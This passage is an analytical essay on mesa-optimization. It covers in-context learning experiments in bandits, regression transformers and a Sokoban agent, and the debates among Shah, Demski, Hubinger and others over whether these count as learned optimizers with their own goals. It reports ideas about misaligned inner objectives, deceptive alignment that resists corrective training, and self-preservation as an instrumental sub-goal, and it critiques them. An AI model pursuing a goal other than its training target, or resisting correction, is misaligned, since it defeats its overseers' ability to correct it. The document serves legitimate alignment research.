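Two of Wang and colleagues' experiments gave results that seem to require thinking ahead. In the first, a bandit had eleven arms. One arm, chosen at random in each episode, gave a reward of 5, and nine others gave 1. The eleventh arm's reward, between 0.1 and 1, identified the valuable arm. For example, a reward of 0.2 meant that the second arm gave 5.

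An agent that pulls the eleventh arm first receives 0.55 on average from that pull, less than the 1.4 it could expect from any other arm. But it can then collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. An agent that tries the other arms one by one until it finds the valuable one would average only 11. The trained network learned to pull the eleventh arm first.

This doesn't require planning, however. The informative arm was in the same position in every episode, so the network could have learned a fixed rule during training: pull the eleventh arm first, then pull the arm that its payout indicates. To follow this rule, the network would have to look up which arm the payout indicates, but it wouldn't have to compare possible plans.

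The second experiment addressed planning more directly. The agent chose between two actions, each leading to state B or state C. The first action led to B with probability 0.75 and to C otherwise, and the second action did the reverse. In each episode, one state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1.

Suppose the agent chooses the second action, happens to reach B, and receives a reward. A simple "model-free" method, which strengthens whatever action came before a reward, would repeat the second action. A "model-based" method, which uses knowledge of where actions lead, would switch to the first action because that action leads to B more often. The trained network behaved like the model-based method, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free.

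Wang and colleagues warn that this pattern has other possible interpretations, one of which is that the network learned a shortcut. The probabilities of reaching B and C never changed between episodes, so the network only had to estimate which state was giving more reward and choose the action most likely to lead there, which it had already learned in training. A better test would also change the transition probabilities from episode to episode, so that the network had to learn where its actions led before it could use that knowledge.

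### The 2020 dispute

In a 2020 LessWrong post, Adam Scholl called the result of a later paper from this line of research a relatively clear example of mesa-optimization. He took it as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce mesa-optimization. He wrote that the researchers hadn't set out to build a second learning algorithm, and that they expected one to emerge whenever a system had memory, learned its weights from rewards, and was trained on a series of related tasks.

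Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic theory, because an agent that can't see which arm is better has to try the arms and respond to what happens. He compared this to a network playing the video game Pong, which moves the paddle according to where the ball is. Nobody finds that surprising, but researchers have long studied "learning algorithms" for bandits, so they describe the same dependence on observations as the emergence of a learning algorithm. Shah objected to people changing their minds about mesa-optimization because of a result they should have expected, not to the word "learning".

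He distinguishes two meanings of "mesa-optimization". If it means that a trained agent adapts without changes to its weights, then any intelligent agent produced by reinforcement learning will do it, and experiments on bandits add nothing. If it means that the weights encode a search algorithm, the experiments provide almost no evidence, because they measured only behavior.

Scholl replied that Wang and colleagues designed the experiment with states B and C to find out what kind of algorithm the network was running, and that their results pointed to planning. He also found it hard to imagine how Duan and colleagues' agent could find targets in mazes quickly and reliably without something that deserved to be called search.

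On the evidence from 2016, Shah is right about internal search. The result with B and C has a simpler explanation. In the maze example, the agent searches by moving through the maze, whereas the 2019 definition requires a search through candidates inside the system, such as comparing several routes before taking a step. An agent could instead explore by a fixed rule, remember roughly where it found the target, and head that way in the second episode.

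For a bandit, the internal procedure could be simpler still. One participant in the discussion pointed to research suggesting that these networks track the statistics an ideal Bayesian agent would need. With two arms, these are just four counts, the rewarded and unrewarded pulls of each arm. If the first arm has given a reward in three of four pulls and the second in one of two, an agent with no initial preference would estimate their reward probabilities as (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67, and (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 0.5. A simple rule could then choose an arm based on these estimates and the number of pulls left. Such a network would learn new tasks by counting, as the transformers that learned Markov chains did.

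The Pong comparison leaves out that a bandit agent has to build up its information over many steps and decide which information to collect, whereas a Pong agent can see the ball on the screen. This makes the bandit agent more fully a learner, though still not a searcher. Hubinger agreed with Shah that the experiments weren't evidence about internal structure. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper's description of the same work as the closest to mesa-optimization, but research can be the closest available without having produced an example.

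### Search, control and learning

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, responded to the dispute by asking whether search was the right thing to look for. In an earlier essay, *Selection vs Control*, he distinguished two kinds of optimization. Selection examines many candidates and keeps a good one, as a planning program does. Control steers a single course of events toward a result, as a thermostat does. Demski considers both kinds meaningful and notes that the 2019 definition covers only selection.

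He applied the same distinction to trained networks. A mesa-searcher runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planner, to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any system that effectively steers toward an objective, whether or not it searches. The bandit agents could therefore be mesa-controllers even if Shah is right.

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that a mesa-controller is as concerning as a mesa-searcher if it is equally effective, because the consequences are the same. He also doubts that a clear line separates the two, since methods range gradually from brute-force search, through heuristic-guided search, efficient methods such as binary search, and direct calculation, to a table of stored answers.

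Richard Ngo, also a safety researcher, objected that the category includes every highly competent policy. In the discussion below the essay, Demski was asked why "competent policy" wouldn't do instead, and responded by excluding completely myopic systems, such as one that answers each question without steering events in any direction. By that standard, the agent that gives up reward on its first pull to earn more later is a better candidate than a regression network, which uses its fitted line only for the next prediction.

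Demski also described a spectrum from locating a task to learning one, using the example of a model that predicts the weather. If rain always lasts two days, the model learns a simple rule. If longer rainy spells make further rain more likely, its predictions of rain improve as it sees more rainy days, which already looks a little like learning. If the pattern itself keeps changing, the model has to infer the current pattern from recent days. At some point, it may be easier for training to produce a model with a general way of adapting than one that stores every pattern.

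The distinction matters for safety because a system that learns new tasks has more room to pursue the wrong goal competently than one that only locates familiar tasks and so stays close to what training taught it. Demski first treated the bandit results as significant evidence that mesa-optimization is common in existing systems, but only as suggestive evidence that inner alignment problems will be common in the near term. After Shah's criticism, he wrote that they provide only a small amount of evidence. He still thought inner alignment problems were more likely than he had before, because he saw nothing to stop future systems from moving further toward learning new tasks.

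Most of Wang and colleagues' agents were near the other end. They trained some agents on bandits whose two payout probabilities always added to 1. In one version, the probabilities were always 0.1 and 0.9, in either order, so the agent only had to identify which of two known bandits it was facing. These agents also did well when the first probability could take any value, but this required little new learning because the task was still to find out which arm was better.

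Agents with this training did worse when the two arms' reward probabilities were independent. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, and the first pull of the 0.8 arm brings a reward. An ideal learner that expects one arm to have probability 0.1 and the other 0.9 would then estimate the second arm's probability at 0.18, so it would have little reason to try that arm. As with the outdated ridge penalty, the agent pursues reward sensibly but on a false assumption, so its worse performance doesn't show that it has a different goal.

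### Reward as an input

In regression, the prompt contains the example pairs, and the weights determine what counts as a good fit. The weights play the same role in reinforcement learning, even though the input includes a reward that seems to specify which outcomes are good. The network repeats actions that produced a reward of 1 only because its weights lead it to do so. Training with the opposite sign could have produced a network that avoids those actions. The agent's tendency to pursue high rewards therefore comes from its weights, and the input determines which outcomes it pursues in a particular episode.

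Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much the input can contribute to the agent's behavior. The agent saw two unfamiliar pictures, one worth 1 and the other −1 for the whole episode. Successful networks chose the right picture from the second trial onward, whichever they had tried first. The test pictures had not appeared in training, so the weights couldn't contain a preference for any of them.

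In the mazes, it is less clear where the agent's objective is represented. The agent received rewards as inputs, but it also saw the maze. If the target looked the same in every maze, an agent optimizing for high reward inputs would have behaved the same throughout training as one optimizing for reaching the target. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example has the same ambiguity. Researchers could resolve it by freezing the weights and then changing the reward for reaching the target.

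| Change after training | Agent that pursues high reward inputs | Agent that pursues the familiar object |
|---|---|---|
| The familiar object gives −1 and a new one gives 1 | Learns to go to the new object | Keeps returning to the familiar object |
| The reward input is always 0 | Has no lasting reason to prefer either object | Still goes to the familiar object |

Duan and colleagues tested larger mazes and additional episodes, but not rewards that conflicted with the target's appearance. Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the bandit tasks, but this provides little evidence about the objective, since nothing else in those tasks could reveal which arm was better.

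An agent that passed the first test would be retargetable in a limited sense, because whoever controlled the reward input could direct it to any goal they could score without changing the weights. But an agent that pursues the reward reading itself has no reason to care whether the reading is accurate. The reading was always accurate in training, so training couldn't have taught the agent to distinguish a high reading from real success.

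### Transformers trained on learning histories

In 2022 Laskin and colleagues introduced Algorithm Distillation, which produces an in-context learner without training it to maximize reward. They recorded the whole learning history of an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks, then trained a transformer to predict each action in these histories from the observations, actions and rewards before it. On new tasks, the transformer's performance improved over successive episodes although its weights stayed the same.

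The two objectives could differ more here than in regression. The base objective is only to predict recorded actions accurately. If the transformer came to choose actions because they would bring more reward, it would have an objective that is not in its training loss.

But imitation can also explain the improvement. Suppose a recorded learner chose the better of two arms 50% of the time in its first episode, 60% in its second and 70% in its third. A transformer that has learned how such histories continue will predict that the learner chooses the better arm about 80% of the time in the fourth. When the transformer acts on its own predictions, its performance rises, even if it represents only what a learner at this stage would do next.

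Laskin and colleagues also reported that the transformer could learn from less data than the algorithm it had imitated. It therefore didn't just replay its source at the same speed, but this isn't proof of a separate goal. A model trained on histories with every second episode left out would also learn faster than the original, because each episode it saw would improve more on the one before. A more informative test would use source algorithms with a consistent flaw, such as giving up on a bandit arm after a single failure. An imitator should reproduce the flaw, while a system that used the rewards it observed to seek more reward might overcome it.

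### Temporal difference learning in a forward pass

Researchers know more about the mechanism in a narrower task, which is to estimate how much future reward a state will bring. The standard method is temporal difference (TD) learning. It compares the current estimate v with the reward r plus the discounted estimate v′ for the next state, and moves v toward that sum:

v ← v + α(r + γv′ − v)

Here α is the step size and γ determines how much later rewards count. In 2024 Jiuqi Wang and colleagues showed that the layers of a linear transformer can carry out such updates on the transitions in a prompt, and that weights that do this can emerge from training on many tasks. Their construction parallels von Oswald and colleagues' for regression, but uses the TD error in place of the ordinary prediction error.

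The difference matters for the 2019 definition because TD learning isn't in general gradient descent on any loss. Suppose a state's value is w times a single feature, which is 1 in the current state and 2 in the next. Let the reward be 0 and γ be 0.9. At w = 1, the TD error is 0.9 × 2 − 1, or 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the TD update raises w to 1.08, and the error grows to 0.864. Gradient descent on half the squared error would lower w to 0.936.

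TD learning usually works well when the transitions come from the policy being evaluated, so this example, which repeats a single transition, is unrepresentative. But it shows that an error signal can drive a sensible learning procedure that does not minimize that signal. An in-context TD learner qualifies as an optimizer about as well as a deep regression network does if an optimizer needs only an error signal and a search through candidates, though the TD learner's objective is harder to state.

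The rewards come from the prompt, while the TD rule is in the transformer's weights. Like regression, the task is prediction. Estimating the value of each state doesn't make the transformer prefer the valuable ones. It would become an agent only if something else used the estimates to choose actions.

### Rewards in a language model's prompt

The Llama model that Demircan and colleagues studied did choose actions, and it played worse when they switched off a feature related to the TD error. Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can also use scores in the prompt to improve at more open-ended tasks. They gave each answer a numerical score and added all earlier answers and scores to the next prompt. The answers improved over successive rounds in a number puzzle, creative writing and simulated science tasks.

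The criterion for success again comes partly from outside the weights, but here the prompt supplies it in two forms, a task description and scores. The model may use the scores to learn which answers were good, or it may benefit just from seeing its earlier attempts and trying something different. Comparing results with real and shuffled scores would distinguish these explanations.

A conflict between the description and the scores would reveal more about the model's objective. For example, the prompt could ask for a clear story while the scores secretly rewarded long sentences. A model that pursued the scores would write longer sentences each round at the expense of clarity, and one that pursued the stated task would not. The result might depend heavily on the model and the wording, because developers train language models to follow instructions, and a model can treat a number labeled "reward"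 as an instruction too.

A model might follow the scores only because the prompt presents them as the measure of success, without having a lasting goal of its own. To show that the objective was in the weights, researchers would need to find a preference that persisted when neither the instructions nor the scores supported it.

### Evidence of internal planning

The commenter davidad, who welcomed the regression results as evidence of mesa-optimizers, predicted that researchers would find an internal planner with a learned goal in Decision Transformers. These transformers are trained on recorded behavior, with each step labeled with the total reward still to come. A user enters a desired total, and the model produces actions that usually went with such totals in its training data. The target is therefore an explicit part of the input, and a request for a low total should produce poor play.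 The design doesn't require planning, because the model could match situations and totals directly to actions, but training might still produce a planner if planning predicted the actions better.

The best evidence for a learned planner comes from a different kind of agent, a recurrent network trained by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. In 2025, Bush and colleagues used probes to find representations in the network of the routes the agent and the boxes would take. Changing these representations changed what the agent did. The plans developed in a way that resembled a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

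This goes well beyond the behavioral evidence from 2016 and makes it much more plausible that ordinary training can produce internal search. But the agent doesn't learn new tasks from rewards as it plays, since the rules and aim of Sokoban are the same in every level. Any goal it has must be in the weights, and it appears to be the one the designers intended. The study identified the agent's plans but didn't identify a separate representation of the goal that researchers could replace.

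Other agents do learn from rewards in context. Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer on navigation tasks in which it had to use earlier experience to find rewards, and then examined how it did so. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to act, which left less to work out at that point. This strategy matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. It is closer to the prepared inputs of the regression networks than to the planner davidad predicted.

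## Whether the word is being stretched

People have used "mesa-optimizer" both for systems like Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, which plans moves in a game, and for regression transformers, which only predict numbers. Whether the word fits depends on the definition, and the field has never agreed on one. Hubinger said on AXRP in 2021 that optimization is notoriously difficult to define, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) acknowledges that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, describes finding one as a core research problem. It adds that even with an exact definition, it might not be possible in practice to tell whether a particular system meets it.

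The rival definitions serve different purposes. Some researchers want to predict how a network will behave on new inputs, and others want to identify systems that could do serious damage. The least-squares learner, a transformer that fits a linear model to its prompt, shows how much these purposes differ.

### Systems that go wrong without searching

The 2019 definition is meant to help with prediction. If researchers can find the objective that a network's search uses, they can predict what the network will do in situations that training didn't test. A deep least-squares learner meets this definition if its later layers correct errors left by earlier ones, but not if it uses a closed formula.

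Critics on the Alignment Forum objected that humans, the standard example of mesa-optimizers, may not meet the definition either. They argued that a person making a decision considers at most three or four options and relies mostly on heuristics, and that the brain doesn't seem to contain an explicit objective for ranking the options. One reply was that some people, such as the September 11 attackers, must have searched through plans. In response, one critic accepted that some organizations deliberate in this way, but had in mind ordinary behavior such as looking for food or talking to people.

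Another reply was that the brain's connections might encode an objective. The critic answered that an objective is explicit only if someone could easily extract it. That demanding standard would exclude many trained networks too. If an error signal that guides a search is enough, people are more likely to qualify.

The critics' second complaint is that a system can pursue the wrong goal without any search. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents collected keys to open chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents still collected all the keys, although they needed only half of them. A small network could competently collect the unneeded keys just by moving toward the nearest one, without comparing candidates or representing an objective.

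The critics therefore preferred to talk about "malign generalization", in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not, and the outcome is worse than if the system had failed completely. Rohin Shah agreed with them and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 paper's sense. One of that paper's co-authors was also willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward used to train it.

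The least-squares learner is at most a mild case of malign generalization. It comes closest when it fits false pairs in a regression prompt, but on long prompts it still predicts better than a network that fails completely and always answers 0. This holds whether the network searches or uses a closed formula.

Dropping the requirement of search has a drawback, however. One way to deal with a misaligned network is to look inside it for its objective and check that objective. This can work only if the network has an objective in a form that researchers can find, so a definition that ignores internal structure doesn't help them decide when to try it. One participant in the debate also thought that bad generalization without a learned optimizer wouldn't be a huge problem, whereas a powerful optimizer with the wrong goal could end the world. On that view, the narrower term is useful because it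 picks out the more dangerous cases.

### Looking for an optimizer module

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training program for alignment researchers in the winter of 2022, criticizes a different assumption: that a network's optimizer would be a separate module, such as a tree search, that researchers could find and isolate. The post compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. The grandmaster relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower, more explicit calculation. The move approximates the result of a search, but the grandmaster does hardly any searching in that second.

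The post's main argument for expecting heuristics is that a forward pass has limited space. An ordinary transformer can't rerun a layer, so it would need a new copy of a repeated step in every layer. With n layers it could do only about n steps of a tree search, and the space would probably be better used for compressed heuristics. Mesa-optimization would then come in degrees. The post suggests that GPT-2 does a little of it, GPT-3 somewhat more and GPT-4 more still, with no sudden start.

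Hubinger and colleagues would agree about the module, since they regard the whole network as the mesa-optimizer. The post's doubts about clean, repeated algorithms are more controversial, and small regression networks are some evidence against them. For example, von Oswald and colleagues' deep linear networks had highly regular weights. But those networks had to solve only one kind of problem, which a single clean procedure solves well, whereas a language model has to handle many kinds with the same layers. When a commenter cited the regression papers as evidence of gradient descent in transformers, the reply was that the papers offered more of an initial hypothesis than a finding.

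The post makes a prediction that could settle part of this. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit, and a standard method builds the answer from the answers for smaller limits. The prediction is that networks trained on small knapsack problems won't rediscover this method but will use heuristics that resemble parts of it. One commenter expected networks with more layers than the largest weight to rediscover it, since they would have room for all the steps.

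According to *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, sparse linear regression might technically count as a search guided by an objective, and so might any attention layer, because it scans many inputs and reweights them. In the post's view, this is an unhelpful way to think about transformers. It focuses on the kind of mesa-optimization that could lead to catastrophe, and it treats long-term planning as the most important ingredient. Its scale runs from a language model that reasons step by step over a long context to an AI that simulates large parts of the world and searches the simulations for the plan that best serves its objective. The least-squares learner falls below the low end of this scale because it makes no plans.

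### Systems that tend toward a target

Alex Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* does not depend on internal structure. He defines an optimizing system as one in which some part of the world moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. The definition is meant to cover both a program that searches for the best value of x and an effort to make a nail factory more productive.

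Gradient descent fits this definition well. If someone replaces the slope with a bad one partway through, further steps bring it back toward the least-squares solution, given a suitable step size. A least-squares learner whose layers correct a disturbed slope in this way would therefore count as an optimizing system, at least while it has layers left to make the correction.

An algorithm that prepares its inputs first would also count, although it doesn't search over slopes. In the worked example, it repeatedly replaces z with z + 0.1(3 − 5z), so z approaches 0.6. If someone sets z to 1, it moves toward 0.6 again, with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 over the next three steps. Under Flint's definition, it doesn't matter that z depends only on the inputs and the query.

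The usual objection is that the definition is too broad. *a new definition of optimizer* gives the example of an unattended toaster, where the bread ends up toasted or burnt however someone rearranges it. Likewise, a rocket set to burn all its fuel ends up with an empty tank wherever it starts. One possible defense is that the target set must be small, which would exclude the rocket because it can have an empty tank in countless positions and at countless speeds. But this defense requires a way to measure the target set's size, and critics have asked whether a system would still qualify if its target set left out only one possible state.

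This problem is less serious for regression, because the target is one slope out of infinitely many. Researchers can also test whether a model meets Flint's definition by disturbing its activations and watching for recovery. But the definition doesn't separate harmless systems from dangerous ones, because the toaster and a power-seeking planner might both qualify.

### Whether an optimizer must care about consequences

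In the comments on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, one reader accepted that the networks run an internal optimization process but denied that this was what people had been worried about. The usual arguments about power-seeking concern consequentialist systems, which choose outputs by estimating their real-world effects. The reader argued that most functions are safe to optimize, such as (x² − 2)². Minimizing it requires only finding the square root of 2 or its negative.

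The least-squares learner fails this standard because its objective covers only past pairs and the size of the coefficients. Even davidad, who had welcomed the results as evidence of mesa-optimizers, agreed that the networks are not consequentialists. He described them as optimizing how well an internal representation fits the data in the prompt.

Another commenter replied that the 2019 definition never mentions consequences, and that requiring them would absurdly disqualify the base optimizer, because gradient descent on a network's weights doesn't seek power or predict what its updates will do to the world. The word "mesa-optimizer" would then lose its meaning, since it refers to an optimizer that another optimizer has produced.

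This is a good reply to anyone who makes consequentialism part of the definition, but the first reader hadn't done that. The reader answered that such systems are optimizers, and that the worry about mesa-optimizers is mostly about consequentialist ones. The same applied to training. Unless something in the training process evaluates the effects of different policies in the real world, it will probably produce a model that imitates its data, not one that finds powerful new strategies. So the two commenters hardly disagreed about the networks, since one was defending a definition and the other was saying which optimizers are dangerous.

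Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, has argued that people in AI safety often confuse two meanings of "optimizer". In the first sense, an optimizer is a system that solves an optimization problem, such as a linear program solver, which finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints. In the second, it is a system that pushes its environment in a particular direction, which a simple reinforcement learning agent can do using only a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. A system can be an optimizer in either sense without being one in the other.

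| System | Searches internally | Steers its environment |
|---|---|---|
| Linear program solver | Yes | No |
| Agent with a table of action values | No | Yes |
| Deep least-squares learner | Probably | No |
| Sokoban agent | Probably | Yes, within the game |

Skalse proposed calling the second kind of system "consequentialist" or "goal-directed". Some participants doubted that the line is sharp, because every program runs on a physical computer and so changes its surroundings. Skalse replied that a linear-programming solver still differs from a program that tries to control the state of its computer, and might even be better at solving linear programs. Another participant suggested using "optimizer" for systems that search and "agent" for those that search over their own actions. The least-squares learner searches over slopes, so it would be an optimizer but not an agent. This seems the clearest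 way to divide the terms, although it leaves out the agent with the table.

The least-squares learner also mostly fails two further standards. It falls short of nostalgebraist's requirement that an optimizer be retargetable, because it fits only one kind of loss, and it falls outside Demski's category of mesa-controllers, because it doesn't steer anything.

### When optimization is the task

A different objection comes from the 2019 paper itself. Hubinger and colleagues say mesa-optimization can arise on any task where optimizing internally helps the model. They contrast it with meta-optimization, "in which the task itself is optimization", such as learning to tune gradient descent. They accept that a system trained on such a task may find a kind of learned optimizer, but say it isn't the kind their paper is about. The difference matters for safety because one of the paper's two main concerns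 is unintended optimization, in which training produces a powerful search that the programmers never asked for.

The first regression transformers look more like meta-optimization than mesa-optimization. Every prompt was a small fitting problem, and the training loss rewarded only good solutions to it. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* relates the training of transformers to gradient-based meta-learning in its abstract. Researchers who train a network on millions of regression problems and get a regression solver have roughly the result they were training for.

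The researchers chose the task of learning from examples, but training determined how the network did it. The loss rewarded accurate predictions however the network arrived at them, so it didn't require an optimizer. A closed formula would have worked equally well, and Hagiwara's small transformers apparently learned one.

The 2019 paper's use of the term also leaves room for networks that researchers deliberately trained to learn new tasks. Hubinger and colleagues write that researchers can do meta-learning by making use of mesa-optimization, and give as examples the agents of Wang and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues, who trained their networks for this purpose. Deliberate training therefore makes mesa-optimization less surprising, but doesn't rule it out.

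The 2023 sequence models weaken the objection further, because they were trained only to predict the next observation. Their internal fitting does seem to have arisen because it helped with that separate task.

Von Oswald and colleagues removed the fitting problem from the loss, but the data still contained it, because they drew a new random matrix for every sequence and a network had to estimate that matrix in some way to predict well. The objection would lose its remaining force if researchers found the same procedure in a model trained on ordinary text, which nobody designed to reward it. Demircan and colleagues took only a first step toward this when they found an error signal in a Llama model.

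### How people now use the word

In machine learning research, "mesa-optimization" now mostly refers to a mechanism. The abstract of *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* describes mesa-optimizers as networks that fit models by gradient descent during a forward pass. The description includes no objective of the network's own and no conflict with the training loss. Theoretical work on in-context learning still uses the word this way. For example, *In-Context Operator Learning on the Space of Probability Measures* (2026) cites "On mesa-optimization in autoregressively trained transformers" next to studies of linear regression.

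Some technical papers describe the same idea without using the word "mesa-optimization". Rød and colleagues discuss viewing the forward pass as "a learned optimization procedure". The MesaNet paper's subtitle describes its method as "locally optimal test-time training". *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) cites MesaNet along with other designs that learn or memorize at test time.

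Safety writing usually gives the word a more threatening sense. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, defines a mesa-optimizer as a learned optimizer "with its own objective" and says misaligned ones may use deception to resist corrective training. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) introduces the mesa-objective as an internal objective that diverges from the training objective. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a mesa-optimizer as an "algorithmic subsystem" that optimizes its own objective instead of the base objective. This definition differs from the 2019 paper in two ways: Hubinger and colleagues warn that the word doesn't mean a subsystem, and they allow the two objectives to agree.

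Technical authors have therefore broadened the original 2019 definition, because they tend to ignore whether the network represents an objective, while safety authors have narrowed it by tending to assume that the objective is a bad one. The technical usage is closer to the original, at least for deep networks that correct their own errors. It is a stretch for single-layer networks, which take only one fixed step.

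*Misaligned by Design* (2025) studies classifiers for which some mistakes are worse than others. It analyzes a trained model "as if it were an optimizer" but does not call it a mesa-optimizer, because that term "seems reserved" for reinforcement learning, large language models and general foundation models, where in-context learning is possible. This is cautious, but it defines the category by the type of model. The 2019 definition does not, so a tiny transformer could qualify under it and a large language model might not.

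The differences cause trouble when an author cites a result about one sense to support a claim about the other. Pierucci and colleagues define mesa-optimization as learned models becoming internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. A few sentences later, they say that further papers explored the mathematical possibility of this hypothesis and analyzed whether transformers learn during the forward pass. They cite, among others, a study of induction heads, which find and copy earlier patterns in a text. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that these papers found divergent goals, and for direct evidence they turn to experiments on goal misgeneralization, such as the one with the keys. But a reader could easily conclude that researchers have found transformers pursuing goals of their own. The regression studies found networks that fit linear models, usually with an objective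 that serves the training loss well.

One way to catch this mistake is to check whether a general statement about mesa-optimizers holds for the least-squares learner. *Against Coercion* states that self-preservation "arises naturally as an instrumental sub-goal of mesa-optimization". This is false for a network that minimizes squared error on the pairs in its prompt, because staying in operation would not reduce that error. The statement needs the condition, given elsewhere in the paper, that the mesa-optimizer can reason and has goals extending into the future. No experiment on in-context regression has shown that this condition holds.

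Someone who knows the word only from technical papers might make the opposite mistake and conclude that mesa-optimizers have turned out to be harmless, because the known examples only fit lines. Squared error on past pairs is a harmless objective for reasons specific to that objective, and a network that searched over its own actions could have a very different one.

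## What the case implies for inner alignment risk

A transformer that fits lines is harmless, but it would still be bad news if its existence made harmful optimizers more likely. How much more likely depends on what else must happen before a trained system pursues a goal its designers didn't choose, and on which of those steps the experiments can provide evidence about.

### From a learned optimizer to a harmful goal

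The argument for inner alignment risk needs several claims to be true together.

| Claim | Evidence from in-context learning |
|---|---|
| Training can produce a network that runs its own optimization | Good, for small transformers on regression and simple dynamical systems |
| The training of large language models does this too | Weak, mainly an error signal in one Llama model |
| The inner objective differs from the base objective | Some, but the differences could also be mistaken assumptions about the data |
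| The inner objective concerns outcomes in the world | None from regression, and unclear for agents that learn from rewards |
| The system pursues that objective competently in new situations | Some for fitting data, none for acting in the world |
| Developers fail to notice or correct the mismatch | None |

A network could run its own optimization, with an objective that differs from its training loss, and still do nothing worse than make bad forecasts. Those forecasts can hurt people, for example if a hospital uses them to set doses, but the network does nothing to resist correction. The danger is more serious when the network's objective is about the state of the world.

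*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, says that a key unknown is which mesa-objectives transformers can support. It calls the evidence for mesa-optimization on simple supervised tasks overwhelming, which is too strong, since a closed formula or simple counting can solve some of these tasks. But it also says it is unclear whether and when training on language produces mesa-optimization, and later studies haven't settled that.

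### An objection answered and an objection left standing

In the 2022 LessWrong discussion, davidad said he thought the regression results defeated one objection to arguments about deceptive alignment. Some people had doubted that training would ever favor an internal optimization algorithm, because it didn't seem an efficient or natural structure for a network to learn. The results don't defeat a different objection, that training favors optimizers that fit data over optimizers that seek outcomes.

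It was reasonable to doubt that training would produce learned optimizers. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) gave reasons on both sides. A general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one long maze, so a preference for simple programs could lead training to the general method. But gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and an optimization algorithm might be useless until much of it is in place. Developers also use far more computation to train a model than to run it once, which favors heuristics worked out in advance.

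In-context regression shows how training can develop an optimizer in small steps, without having to find the whole algorithm at once. A single layer of linear attention already makes a useful prediction, and each further layer can reduce the remaining error.

It is doubtful whether a planner for the real world could develop as easily. A comment on the post by Hubinger and colleagues argued that search carries over to new situations only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. In regression all of this is cheap. The options are the possible slopes, the consequence of a slope is a prediction for each example, and subtracting that prediction from the target shows how good it is. A system that runs a company would find each of these difficult. The regression transformers are therefore an existence proof for about the easiest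 kind of search there is. (The Sokoban agent is better evidence for learned planning, although its game has fixed rules.)

In 2019, another reader noticed that the original framework said little about supervised learning, in which a network learns to match given answers. The reader warned that a predictor trained this way on diverse data might also become a mesa-optimizer. AI developers might overlook this because it seems counterintuitive. The warning has held up well, since researchers trained the regression transformers and the sequence models only to predict.

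According to the objection, training favors fitting data because a network that only has to predict gains nothing from preferring one state of the world to another. Any machinery for pursuing such a preference would be wasted. A possible reply is that language models predict text written by people who have goals. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that predicting human behavior might require running something like human judgment, "complete with internal motives". A commenter called this argument pretty speculative, and regression can't test it because the data doesn't involve anyone with motives. In 2020 Hubinger also agreed with a claim that an inner learner is about as likely to be agentic in a text predictor as in a system trained on rewards. The inner learners found so far in pure predictors fit data, but researchers looked for them on tasks that required little else.

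### How far to change one's mind

Demski and Shah disagreed about a similar question in 2020, after the bandit experiments. Demski had come to think inner alignment problems were more likely, mostly because he expected systems to keep moving toward learning on the fly, where their training data constrain them less. He had previously thought of them as a "black swan", a rare event that nobody sees coming. Shah didn't object to this reasoning and wasn't sure how else anyone could think about it, but he thought the experiments themselves shouldn't change anyone's estimate because their result was predictable.

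An update with invented numbers shows what the disagreement is about. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that mesa-optimizers are common, meaning that ordinary training often produces them. Suppose also that the finding has a probability of 0.9 if they are common and 0.6 if they are not. Bayes' rule then gives

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66

or about 27%. The result depends on how surprising the finding would be if mesa-optimizers were rare.

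| Attitude to the finding (illustrative) | Probability if common | Probability if not common | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhat more likely if they are common | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| To be expected either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20% |
| Very surprising unless they are common | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |

Shah's position on the bandits corresponds to the 20% in the table. Someone who had thought neural networks could not run any optimizer would be closer to 69%.

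The probability we should have assigned to the regression results in advance depends on how we describe them. A transformer trained on regression prompts was almost certain to become good at regression in any case, but it was less certain that its weights would closely match gradient descent, because other methods could have given similar predictions. Shah's argument therefore applies less well here than it did to the bandits, although later proofs about single linear layers make the one-layer match less surprising in hindsight.

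Counting related results as independent would also be a mistake. Many of the same researchers did the 2023 work on sequence models, which addressed a closely related problem, and anyone who accepted the first result should have found the second fairly likely. Making the same update again for the 2023 work would therefore raise the belief too far, from 27% to 36%.

The 27% is a belief about mesa-optimizers in general. Suppose the same person gives a 30% chance that, if they are common, some of them will seek outcomes in the world. The probability of both is then 6% before the finding and about 8% after it. But the known examples from regression all fit data, which might lower the 30%. If it fell to 22%, the combined probability would return to 6%. The finding could therefore make learned optimizers more credible without doing the same for dangerous ones.

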